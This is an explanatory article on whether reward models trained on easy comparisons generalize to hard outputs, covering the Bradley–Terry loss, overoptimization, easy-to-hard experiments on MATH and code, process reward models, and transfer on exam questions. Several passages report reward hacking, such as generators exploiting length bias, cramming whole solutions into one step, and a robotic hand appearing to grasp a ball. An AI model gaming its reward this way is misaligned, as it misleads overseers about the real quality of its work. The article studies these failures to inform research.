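# Do reward models trained on easy comparisons work on hard outputs?

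## How reward models learn from comparisons, and why the labels cover easy items

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores outputs, such as answers to questions, summaries or a few seconds of a robot's movement. The score should be higher the more people would like the output. Developers train the model on comparisons, which are pairs of outputs for the same task with a label marking the better one. The trained model then scores outputs that nobody has compared, in place of the human labellers. Reward models are a core part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers used to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

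People judge some outputs much better than others. Almost anyone can tell which of two short replies answers a question about train times, but only an expert can tell which of two forty-page proofs is sound, and that may take a week. Labels therefore mostly cover easy items, meaning those the available raters can judge reliably. Much of a reward model's value would come from scoring hard items, which those raters cannot judge. Easy-to-hard generalization means performing well on hard items after training only on labels for easy ones.

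Labels have favored easy items since the modern form of the method began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on the judgments of non-expert contractors. Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the average judgment took three to five seconds. Contractors could mark a pair as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those pairs out of the training data.

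### From a comparison to a training signal

The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of output a. The probability that a beats b then depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as a pulls ahead. Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and for one comparison the loss is

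loss = −ln P(chosen output beats rejected output)

Suppose a scores 2, b scores 1, and the rater chose a. The difference is 1, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the rater had chosen b, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the rater's choice. That is about 0.27 when the rater chose a, but less than 0.01 for a pair whose scores already differ by 5 in the right direction, so the model learns very little from pairs it already orders correctly and with confidence.

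These scores have no absolute meaning, because adding ten to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between scores. According to the same survey, developers usually replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. If they train only that layer, the procedure reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two outputs. If a feature never differs between the two outputs in any labelled pair, the labels contain no information about its weight.

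### What the scores are for, and why optimization finds the errors

Developers can use a trained reward model to compare two systems by the average scores of their outputs. In best-of-n, they sample n outputs from a language model for the same task and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It usually includes a penalty on the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also lists selecting training data as a use of reward models.

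Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both select for high scores, so errors matter more than their average size suggests. A score is true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring output among a hundred is probably good, but its error is probably also large and positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The fraction of a score gain that reflects better quality is then the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, that fraction is half. In this simple case, selecting harder still raises quality, though by less than it raises the score.

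"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, so the "true" score of any output could be computed without asking people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimized against a smaller model, the true score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, the true score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000.

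Independent noise cannot produce this kind of fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if the longer answer was better in all the labelled pairs, a reward model may have learned to give longer answers higher scores. Heavy selection then yields answers so long that more length no longer helps.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) starts from the premise that true quality levels off or degrades as training maximizes a learned reward. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that games the score. The models' average pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, where guessing would give 50%. A model with 20 billion parameters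 did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of gaming.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

A reward model can fail on hard items because raters mislabelled them (label noise). It can also fail when every label is correct but no hard items were labelled, which is a failure of coverage. Coverage is how well the labelled distribution (the mix of tasks and outputs that people compared) represents the deployment distribution (the mix that the reward model scores in use).

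*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies strong models trained on labels from weaker ones. Some of its experiments compare random label errors with errors that follow a pattern. They use classification and chess tasks rather than reward modelling, so the results carry over by analogy. In one experiment, the researchers randomly flipped labels on a set of science questions and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was substantially more accurate than the labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. The researchers then used equally accurate labels from a weaker classifier whose predictions the stronger one could reproduce exactly. The stronger classifier learned the mistakes too and was barely more accurate than the weaker one. Human mistakes on hard items probably also have patterns, since a rater who cannot follow a proof may go by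 its confident tone. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage by keeping every label correct and varying only the difficulty of the training items. They measured an item's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right, trained on equal numbers of items below each difficulty cutoff, and tested on the same full set. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder items, so training on easy items alone reduced accuracy even though the labels were correct. Large models trained on easy items still often did well.

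The results were weaker in chess. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300 Elo, the chess rating scale, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 and above. The training often helped on puzzles rated up to about 1,500, but on the hardest ones the models did about as well as they had without it, or slightly worse.

Methods that reduce label noise don't improve coverage, and some reduce it. Using ten raters per pair averages out careless mistakes, but only on the pairs they see. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that raters could not compare, which gives cleaner labels by removing difficult items. In *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh suggests, as one option, training a reward model only on comparisons where the rater was confident, which would also reduce both noise and coverage.

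Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that if Bradley–Terry scores can represent people's preferences, minimizing the loss recovers those preferences for the pairs that occur in the comparison data. The guarantee does not apply to other pairs, though a further bound relates accuracy on a test distribution to how well the compared pairs cover it. They also trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested each version on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks. Another reward model supplied the test labels. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% pairwise accuracy. Training on the other three datasets gave 74.0% to 78.4%, a shortfall they attribute partly to coverage and partly to smaller gaps between the scores.

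Correct labels on easy comparisons can leave hard ones undecided. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length (1 for long, 0 for short), each multiplied by a weight. In every easy comparison, the correct answer is also the longer one, so the two scores differ by the sum of the weights, and the loss depends only on that sum. In the hard comparison, the correct answer is the shorter one, so the scores differ by the correctness weight minus the length weight, which the loss on easy comparisons does not determine.

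| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Probability that the correct answer wins, easy pair | Probability that the correct answer wins, hard pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three rows fit the easy comparisons equally well, with a loss of about 0.13, and a million more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. A common safeguard, a penalty on the squares of the weights, would favour the middle row, which gives each answer in the hard pair an even chance of being preferred. Length is a realistic feature to use here because Gao and colleagues saw optimized models produce very long answers where a short one would have been better, a symptom of length bias.

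Something other than the labels has to determine whether the reward model learns correctness or a feature that accompanies it in the easy pairs, and the main candidate is what the model learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user asked for, so the labels need only draw out this knowledge. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on correctness being easier to learn than length, tone or any other accompanying feature, and only experiments can show whether it is.

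### Four gaps between labels and use

The most obvious way deployment outputs can differ from labeled ones is in difficulty. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human could reliably check for faithfulness or safety. But difficulty has no single scale. A puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, it tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context may make them easier for small models.

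Ansh objects to ranking all tasks by difficulty. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as AI safety research, and people may have put more work into learning how to evaluate the protocols. On this view, it is better to collect strong labels in a field that is hard but checkable and hope the training transfers to other fields.

A second gap is length. The contractors in the 2017 study compared two-second clips, but the robots had to behave well for much longer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its moments, so a model that learns the value of each moment can score behaviour of any length. The quality of a text is rarely the sum of the quality of its parts. The last chapter of a report can contradict the first, and a rater who compared single paragraphs would miss the contradiction.

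The raters whom developers can hire by the thousand generally lack the expertise to judge a diagnosis or a contract. Zhong and colleagues name differences in raters' expertise as a source of noisy labels, and say it may be a significant one in knowledge-intensive tasks. Developers may therefore get wrong labels if lay raters judge expert work, or no labels for that work if they leave it out.

Robots also face a gap between simulation and reality. A simulator produces clips with little effort and without damaging hardware, but a physical robot is subject to friction, lighting and wear that the simulator may get wrong. Zhong and colleagues list this gap among the problems still to solve. In practice the four gaps overlap, and a long expert document has at least three of them at once.

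### Testing on items that nobody can label

The standard test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy on comparisons held out from training. These come from the same distribution as the training comparisons, so a model that has learned to prefer longer answers rather than correct ones can still get a perfect score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), studies of reward hacking show that high accuracy on the training distribution does not necessarily mean good results after optimization.

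Reward models can transfer poorly even between datasets of the same general kind. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from small ones. One large model, trained on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3 with a method meant to improve transfer, beat its small teacher by 0.33 points on held-out pairs from that dataset but fell 2.61 points below it on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The two datasets differ in prompts, style and labelling rules, and neither was designed to be harder, so this is evidence about coverage in general rather than about difficulty.

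Testing whether a reward model generalizes from easy items to hard ones requires trusted labels on hard items. Developers who had plenty of those labels could train on them and would not need to rely on this generalization. In real deployment, they do not have them. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay by a member of Burns and colleagues' team about their work, describes using a model on tasks that nobody can evaluate as a "leap of faith on generalization", though extremely expensive checks are possible in rare cases.

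Researchers work around this by picking items that are hard for a stand-in for the human rater but whose answers the researchers know. Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the limited human and kept the true labels for scoring. Gao and colleagues treated one reward model as the truth for others, which leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) train on an easy labelled set and test on a harder one with known answers. They acknowledge that no such answers would exist for real tasks beyond human ability.

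A stand-in can make transfer look easier than it is. Burns and colleagues warn that their models had read a lot of human-level work during pretraining, so the "hard" items may have been partly familiar, whereas pretraining offers no comparable examples of work that no human can do. They add that small models may make different mistakes from people. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are also too easy because they often lack any misleading feature that a model represents more strongly than truth.

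Mathematics suits the stand-in design unusually well. Many problems have a final answer that anyone can check against a key, and the MATH dataset includes human difficulty grades from 1 to 5, so researchers can withhold the labels on the hard problems during training and use them for testing.

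## Mathematics and code: graders trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment on MATH in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Training could use worked solutions and final answers for the easy problems, but only the questions for the hard ones. They tested on MATH500, a standard selection of 500 problems from all five levels, a little over half of them hard.

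Sun and colleagues built both the reward models and the generators, which write the solutions, from Llemma, an open language model for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters (7B or 34B). They trained on data from PRM800K and MetaMath. PRM800K contains solutions by a version of GPT-4, with human labels on each step. MetaMath contains solutions by ChatGPT, and its step labels come from Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that rates a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the known final answer. Both datasets label single solutions or steps rather than pairs, so these reward models learn to predict "correct" or "incorrect" instead of fitting Bradley–Terry scores, but the question is still whether they transfer from easy problems to hard ones.

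### Outcome, process and combined reward models

An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer matches the key. A process reward model learns from a label on every step and gives each step a probability of being correct. Sun and colleagues combined these probabilities into one score by multiplying them for voting and taking the lowest one for best-of-n. Three steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 give a product of 0.77. If the second step's rating drops to 0.1, the product is 0.09, so one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. Sun and colleagues also trained a combined model on both kinds of label.

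Majority voting samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three of five solutions answer 36, with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other two answer 10, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Majority voting returns 36, but weighted voting returns 10, because the scores total 0.4 for 36 and 1.4 for 10.

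Sun and colleagues give a real example. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway, and the problem asks for the hallway's length in metres. The robot moves at 400 metres an hour, so the answer is 10. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 and only 99 gave 10, but the combined reward model's scores added up to 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10. One wrong solution, which equated kilometres per hour with metres per second, scored below 0.0001, while a correct solution scored 0.74.

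### Results from re-ranking

Generators trained only on easy problems did slightly worse on the whole test set than generators trained on all five levels. Llemma-34B on MetaMath had the largest gap, scoring 32.2% after easy training and 35.4% after full training, with one answer per question. In the other three pairings of model size and data, the gap was 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Adding a reward model helped much more. With both the 34B generator and its reward model trained on easy problems, re-ranking 1,024 samples per question gave 52.5% on MATH500, compared with 46.0% for majority voting over 256 samples from the same generator. The advantage of weighted voting over majority voting was larger on the hard levels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports it as 8–10% on those levels. A 7B reward model also improved the 34B generator's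 results, so the reward model didn't have to be as large as the generator.

Best-of-n did worse than weighted voting and only about as well as majority voting. Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is the over-optimization Gao and colleagues described. Weighted voting is less vulnerable to this because one solution with an inflated score can add at most 1 to its answer's total.

The transfer also varied by topic, working best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability. For many level 5 problems, the generator produced no correct solution even in 1,024 attempts, so no reward model could have picked one out.

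### Reinforcement learning: most of the gain was on easy problems

Sun and colleagues then used the reward models to train 7B generators with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and with several rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards the generator for solutions it writes during training. DPO trains the generator to favour the better of two solutions. The table gives the most informative runs. "Known answers" are the problems for which the generator earned a reward for matching the answer key.

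| Data and method | Questions | Known answers | Process rewards | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before RL | – | – | – | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| PRM800K, PPO | easy | easy | no | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| PRM800K, PPO | all | all | no | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| PRM800K, PPO | all | easy | yes | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, before RL | – | – | – | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
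| MetaMath, PPO | easy | easy | no | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| MetaMath, PPO | all | all | no | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| MetaMath, PPO | all | easy | yes | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath, DPO | easy | easy | yes | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath, DPO | all | easy | yes | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The best overall score, 34.0%, beat the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on all five levels. Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence that reward models trained on easy problems help on harder ones. But the overall score combines easy and hard problems, and the percentages imply that 262 of the 500 were hard. On PRM800K, PPO with process rewards solved 48 more problems than the starting generator, but only 7 of them were hard. On MetaMath, it solved 26 more, of which 3 were hard.

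Even these few hard problems aren't all due to the reward model. PPO on easy questions, with reward only for matching the answer key, had already reached 14.1% and 15.3% on the hard levels. Adding the hard questions and the process rewards brought two more correct answers in each case. An accuracy of about 13% on 262 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points, or five problems, so a gain of two problems can't be distinguished from no gain.

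The reward model looks worse in the DPO runs on MetaMath. DPO matched the best PPO result without using any hard questions. When Sun and colleagues added hard questions, with only the reward model judging the answers, accuracy on the hard levels fell from 16.0% to 10.7% (from 42 problems solved to 28). This is a single run and the drop may be due to chance, but it is larger than any gain on hard problems in the table.

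The fully supervised runs are also a weak baseline, so beating them means less than it seems to. PPO did worse on the hard levels with the correct answers to all the problems than with only the easy answers (10.7% against 14.1% on PRM800K). The generator solves about one hard problem in eight, so it rarely earns a reward on them, and the hard answers were probably a poor training signal for it.

Sun and colleagues also used answers to hard problems, which their design was supposed to withhold. They chose when to stop each run by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels.

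### Code

For programming, Sun and colleagues used APPS, a collection of problems at introductory, interview and competition level. They trained Code Llama generators and outcome reward models on the easy problems. The table shows how often at least one of n sampled programs was correct, which is the highest accuracy best-of-n could reach with a perfect reward model.

| Generator | Samples | Introductory (%) | Interview (%) | Competition (%) |
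|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 16 | 39.0 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| 34B | 1 | 19.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 34B | 16 | 44.0 | 18.3 | 8.0 |

The competition problems, the hardest in this test, can show little transfer. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 100 competition problems, so a perfect reward model choosing among 16 programs from the larger generator would pick a correct program for 8 of them, and one that had learned nothing from the easy problems would do so for about 2. Interview problems are a better test because their range is wider, from 5.3% to 18.3%, but the MATH experiments are still stronger evidence.

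### Do reward models transfer better than generators?

Sun and colleagues conclude that reward models trained on easy problems work on hard ones, because re-ranking helped more on the hard levels. The intuition is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. But their comparison doesn't establish their conclusion. They measured how much worse generators did when trained only on easy problems by training others on all five levels. They had no such reference point for re-ranking, because they trained those reward models only on easy problems. The re-ranking results measure the gain over majority voting, which is wrong more often on hard problems and so leaves more for any useful reward model to correct.

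The generators also lost less from easy training than the overall scores suggest. On the hard levels, the 7B generator trained on easy problems did slightly better than the one trained on everything (12.2% against 9.9% on PRM800K, and 14.9% against 13.7% on MetaMath). These differences of six and three problems are too small to show that easy training is better, but they leave no deficit for a reward model to improve on. Results for generators in other papers are mixed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that easy data recovered 70–100% of the benefit of hard data, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer across ten levels of difficulty.

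So the MATH results support the narrower claim that a reward model trained on easy problems can be useful for choosing among solutions to harder ones. A plausible reason is that the model checks solutions step by step. A level 5 solution is longer and needs better ideas than a level 2 solution, but many of its steps are the same substitutions and simplifications. A model that can check those steps has, in effect, already been trained on much of the hard material.

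Sun and colleagues measured how accurately each 7B reward model classified individual steps and whole solutions as right or wrong, on balanced sets where guessing would give 50%. The process model classified 80.4% of steps and 63.5% of solutions correctly, the outcome model 64.3% and 71.7%, and the combined model 79.8% and 74.4%. Yet the process and outcome models were about equally good at re-ranking, with the process model slightly ahead on hard problems. Explicit step labels therefore can't be the whole explanation.

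Outcome models may learn to check steps anyway. The outcome model's predictions agreed more with the process model's than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Recognizing a bad step may be easier to learn than working out the answer. Larger experiments, however, favour step labels on harder problems. Liu and colleagues collect several, including one with GPT-4 on MATH in which best-of-n reached 78.2% with a process model and 72.4% with an outcome model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the corresponding figures from another team were 85.9% and 85.2%. The two experiments used different generators and numbers of samples, so difficulty is only one possible reason for the larger gap on MATH.

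Almost every stage uses known final answers. They supply the labels for outcome models and Math-Shepherd, and the rewards for reinforcement learning. Weighted voting also needs short answers, because it has to recognize when two solutions agree, and there is no obvious way to count votes on a proof or a legal opinion.

A correct final answer is also weaker evidence of correct reasoning on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions with correct final answers and found at least one faulty step in 3.5% of them on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the last two of which include olympiad-level problems. Labeling a solution correct because its final answer is correct is therefore rarely misleading on grade-school problems, but it is misleading about half the time on the hardest set.

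### Process reward models on harder problems

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 73.7% on MATH500 for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and a single answer per question, well above the 34B model's score with 1,024 answers per question. In the same preliminary test, training on level 3 problems instead of level 5 lowered the score only to 72.4%. Level 5 MATH problems are no longer hard in any useful sense, and later work tests reward models on harder problems and on the output of stronger generators.

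In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions or say that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that accepts everything gets zero. Zheng and colleagues tested process reward models alongside general language models prompted to look for errors.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
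|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

All the scores fall with difficulty, but at very different rates. The most informative comparison is between Skywork's model and the one Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, which both build on Qwen2.5-Math. Skywork's model scored slightly higher on GSM8K but less than half as high on Omni-MATH. The PRM800K model had also seen no olympiad-level labels, because PRM800K covers only MATH problems, but people wrote the labels it was trained on. Zheng and colleagues blame the automatic labelling used to train the open models they tested. This method rates a step by whether a particular generator can get from it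 to the right answer, and a generator can reach the right answer through mistaken steps.

Part of Skywork's fall may instead come from the cutoff used to separate right steps from wrong ones. The model scores each step, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K. A cutoff chosen on these easy problems may be wrong for hard ones even if the scores still rank the steps sensibly.

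Labels for the hard problems were difficult to get even here. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but hesitated so much over olympiad problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions being labeled, mostly because the annotators could not agree. These probably included the hardest cases, so the benchmark may understate how far the scores fall.

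*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) went further, using 80 recent competition problems, most of them open-ended, and 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 on the same task here. When it only had to classify each step as right or wrong, its balanced accuracy was 55.8%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5, prompted to classify the steps without special training, got 86.5%.

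The greater difficulty of the problems may not explain all of this drop, because the generators were also much stronger and most of the solutions were proofs. A step in a proof can fail because it is not justified well enough, and a process reward model that has learned whether a step could lead to a correct short answer has never had to judge justification.

### Stronger generators make less visible mistakes

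*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated problem difficulty from the strength of the model that wrote the solution. The graders were 15 prompted language models rather than trained process reward models, so the results apply to process reward models only by analogy. Each model judged solutions written by all 15, and the problems included 2,347 in mathematics. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the average rate at which the models solved it.

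Harder problems mainly made the models reject correct solutions more often. Models often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the answers, and on hard problems their own answer is more likely to be wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved this kind of mistake. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often the models caught wrong solutions.

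Wrong solutions were harder to catch when they came from a stronger generator. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, whereas a strong one may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. More capable judges did better on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems their balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%.

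This fits what Pandit and colleagues found in prompted models, where the weaker ones accepted almost every step. It also suggests a problem for easy-to-hard generalization, because developers most want a reward model for the output of their strongest generator, whose errors are the hardest to detect. A reward model trained on weaker models' errors may have learned features that don't identify those of the stronger generator.

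*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) tests this directly with a process reward model trained on labels from a weaker generator's solutions. The reward model still improved best-of-n for a stronger generator, but by less. The suggested reason is again the automatic labels. A step gets a low score if the weak generator can't finish a solution from it, even if a stronger generator could have reached the right answer. The experiment also showed reward hacking when the weaker reward model guided the stronger generator.

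Pandit and colleagues offer limited grounds for optimism. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was almost always higher than the share they had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows that these models do better than accepting everything, but it doesn't show that checking is much easier than solving.

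Reward models that reason before scoring are more promising. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a process reward model that writes out its reasoning and runs code to check each step, and it beat earlier process reward models on ProcessBench. Liu and colleagues compared reward models with and without reasoning, built on the same base model. On GSM8K, which resembled the training data, the reasoning version scored 93.4% and the other about 91%. On MATH500, which did not resemble it, the scores were 44.6% and about 39%. A larger advantage on unfamiliar and harder problems is what we would expect if reasoning lets the model work out what it never had labels for. Reasoning also makes every score slower and more expensive to produce.

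### Reinforcement learning with process reward models since 2025

Process reward models have worked less well in reinforcement learning than in re-ranking. Liu and colleagues describe one study in which training on process rewards alone ended in reward hacking and collapse. They also report that generators learn to add correct but unnecessary steps, or to write very few steps. According to their paper, some developers penalize length to counter a length bias in the process reward model.

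*ScalePRM* (2025) found a simple exploit. The reward was the share of steps that the process reward model accepted, so the generators learned to put the whole solution into a single step, which earned a perfect score if the model accepted it. In one set of runs, however, training raised accuracy from 78.2% to 83.6% on MATH500 and from 9.6% to 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, a competition with much harder problems. The process reward models were trained without an answer key, which makes this some of the best evidence that learned step scores can improve a generator on hard problems.

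Adding a reward for correct final answers does not reliably prevent reward hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a process reward model trained on step labels with one trained without them, each used alone and with a final-answer reward. With the model trained on step labels, training ended in reward hacking for every generator tested, even when the final-answer reward was added. With the other model, the generators specialized in mathematics trained successfully, but a general-purpose one still showed milder hacking.

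## Exam questions: how far training on easy questions carries to hard ones

Exam questions cover more subjects than competition mathematics and are rated for difficulty in more ways. Two studies using exam questions reached nearly opposite conclusions. Hase and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy questions were often almost as useful as hard ones for training models to answer hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that training helped mainly on questions about as difficult as the training questions.

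Both studies trained models to answer questions, whereas a reward model scores answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models. The studies test whether training on labels for easy items helps a model use what it already knows on hard ones, which a reward model must also do. Poor transfer in these studies wouldn't rule out better transfer in a reward model, since Sun and colleagues argue that reward models transfer better than generators.

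### Easy questions as a substitute for hard ones

Hase and colleagues used four datasets: ARC, MMLU, StrategyQA and GSM8K. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions for US school grades 3 to 8. MMLU is a large collection of exam questions, from which they took the high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

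They measured difficulty in seven ways:

- the school grade or education level;
- an expert's rating;
- the kind of thinking required, from remembering to evaluating;
- the length of the question;
- the length of the answer;
- the number of reasoning steps;
- how little probability smaller language models gave to the right answer.

No dataset had all seven measures of difficulty. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, but models did worse on harder questions under almost every measure.

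The main model was Llama-2-70B, pretrained but not instruction-tuned, and there were three training methods. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. QLoRA trains a small set of added weights. A linear probe learns to score a candidate answer from the model's internal representation of the question and that answer, without changing the model. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the prediction. Like a reward model, the probe scores each candidate separately, but developers usually train a reward model's other layers too. QLoRA and the probe each had 160 training questions.

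The study's main metric is the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" is the accuracy after training on easy questions, "hard" is the accuracy after training on hard ones, and "unsupervised" is the accuracy of the same model with no training examples. If these are 58%, 60% and 50%, training on easy questions raises accuracy by eight points and training on hard ones raises it by ten, so SGR is 80%.

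SGR becomes unstable when training on hard questions improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose accuracy is 58% without supervision, 59% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones. SGR is then 50%, but a one-point change in the easy figure would move it to 0% or 100%. In the first example, the same change would move it only to 70% or 90%.

Hase and colleagues report that SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. These are the results for in-context learning on hard test questions:

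| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | SGR (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96 | ± 10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98 | ± 36 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 100 | ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97 | ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72 | ± 93 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79 | ± 60 |

Only the ARC results are precise enough to show that easy questions were nearly as good as hard ones. The MMLU result is compatible with an SGR of 38%, and the StrategyQA result with no benefit at all. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but they tested only whether SGR differs from zero, and for MMLU and StrategyQA the p-value was about 0.08. Even on ARC there was little to gain, since ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy on the whole dataset only from 85.9% to 91.8%.

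Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, so the model must already have learned most of what it needed. Hase and colleagues suggest that examples of any difficulty encourage the model to answer from its internal representation of what is true, which may not depend on how hard the question is. If so, a reward model could benefit in the same way.

The examples may help only by showing the model how to format its answers. To check, Hase and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format can't explain the whole gain, though it could explain a good part of it. They also could not rule out that the models had memorized some of the test questions during pretraining.

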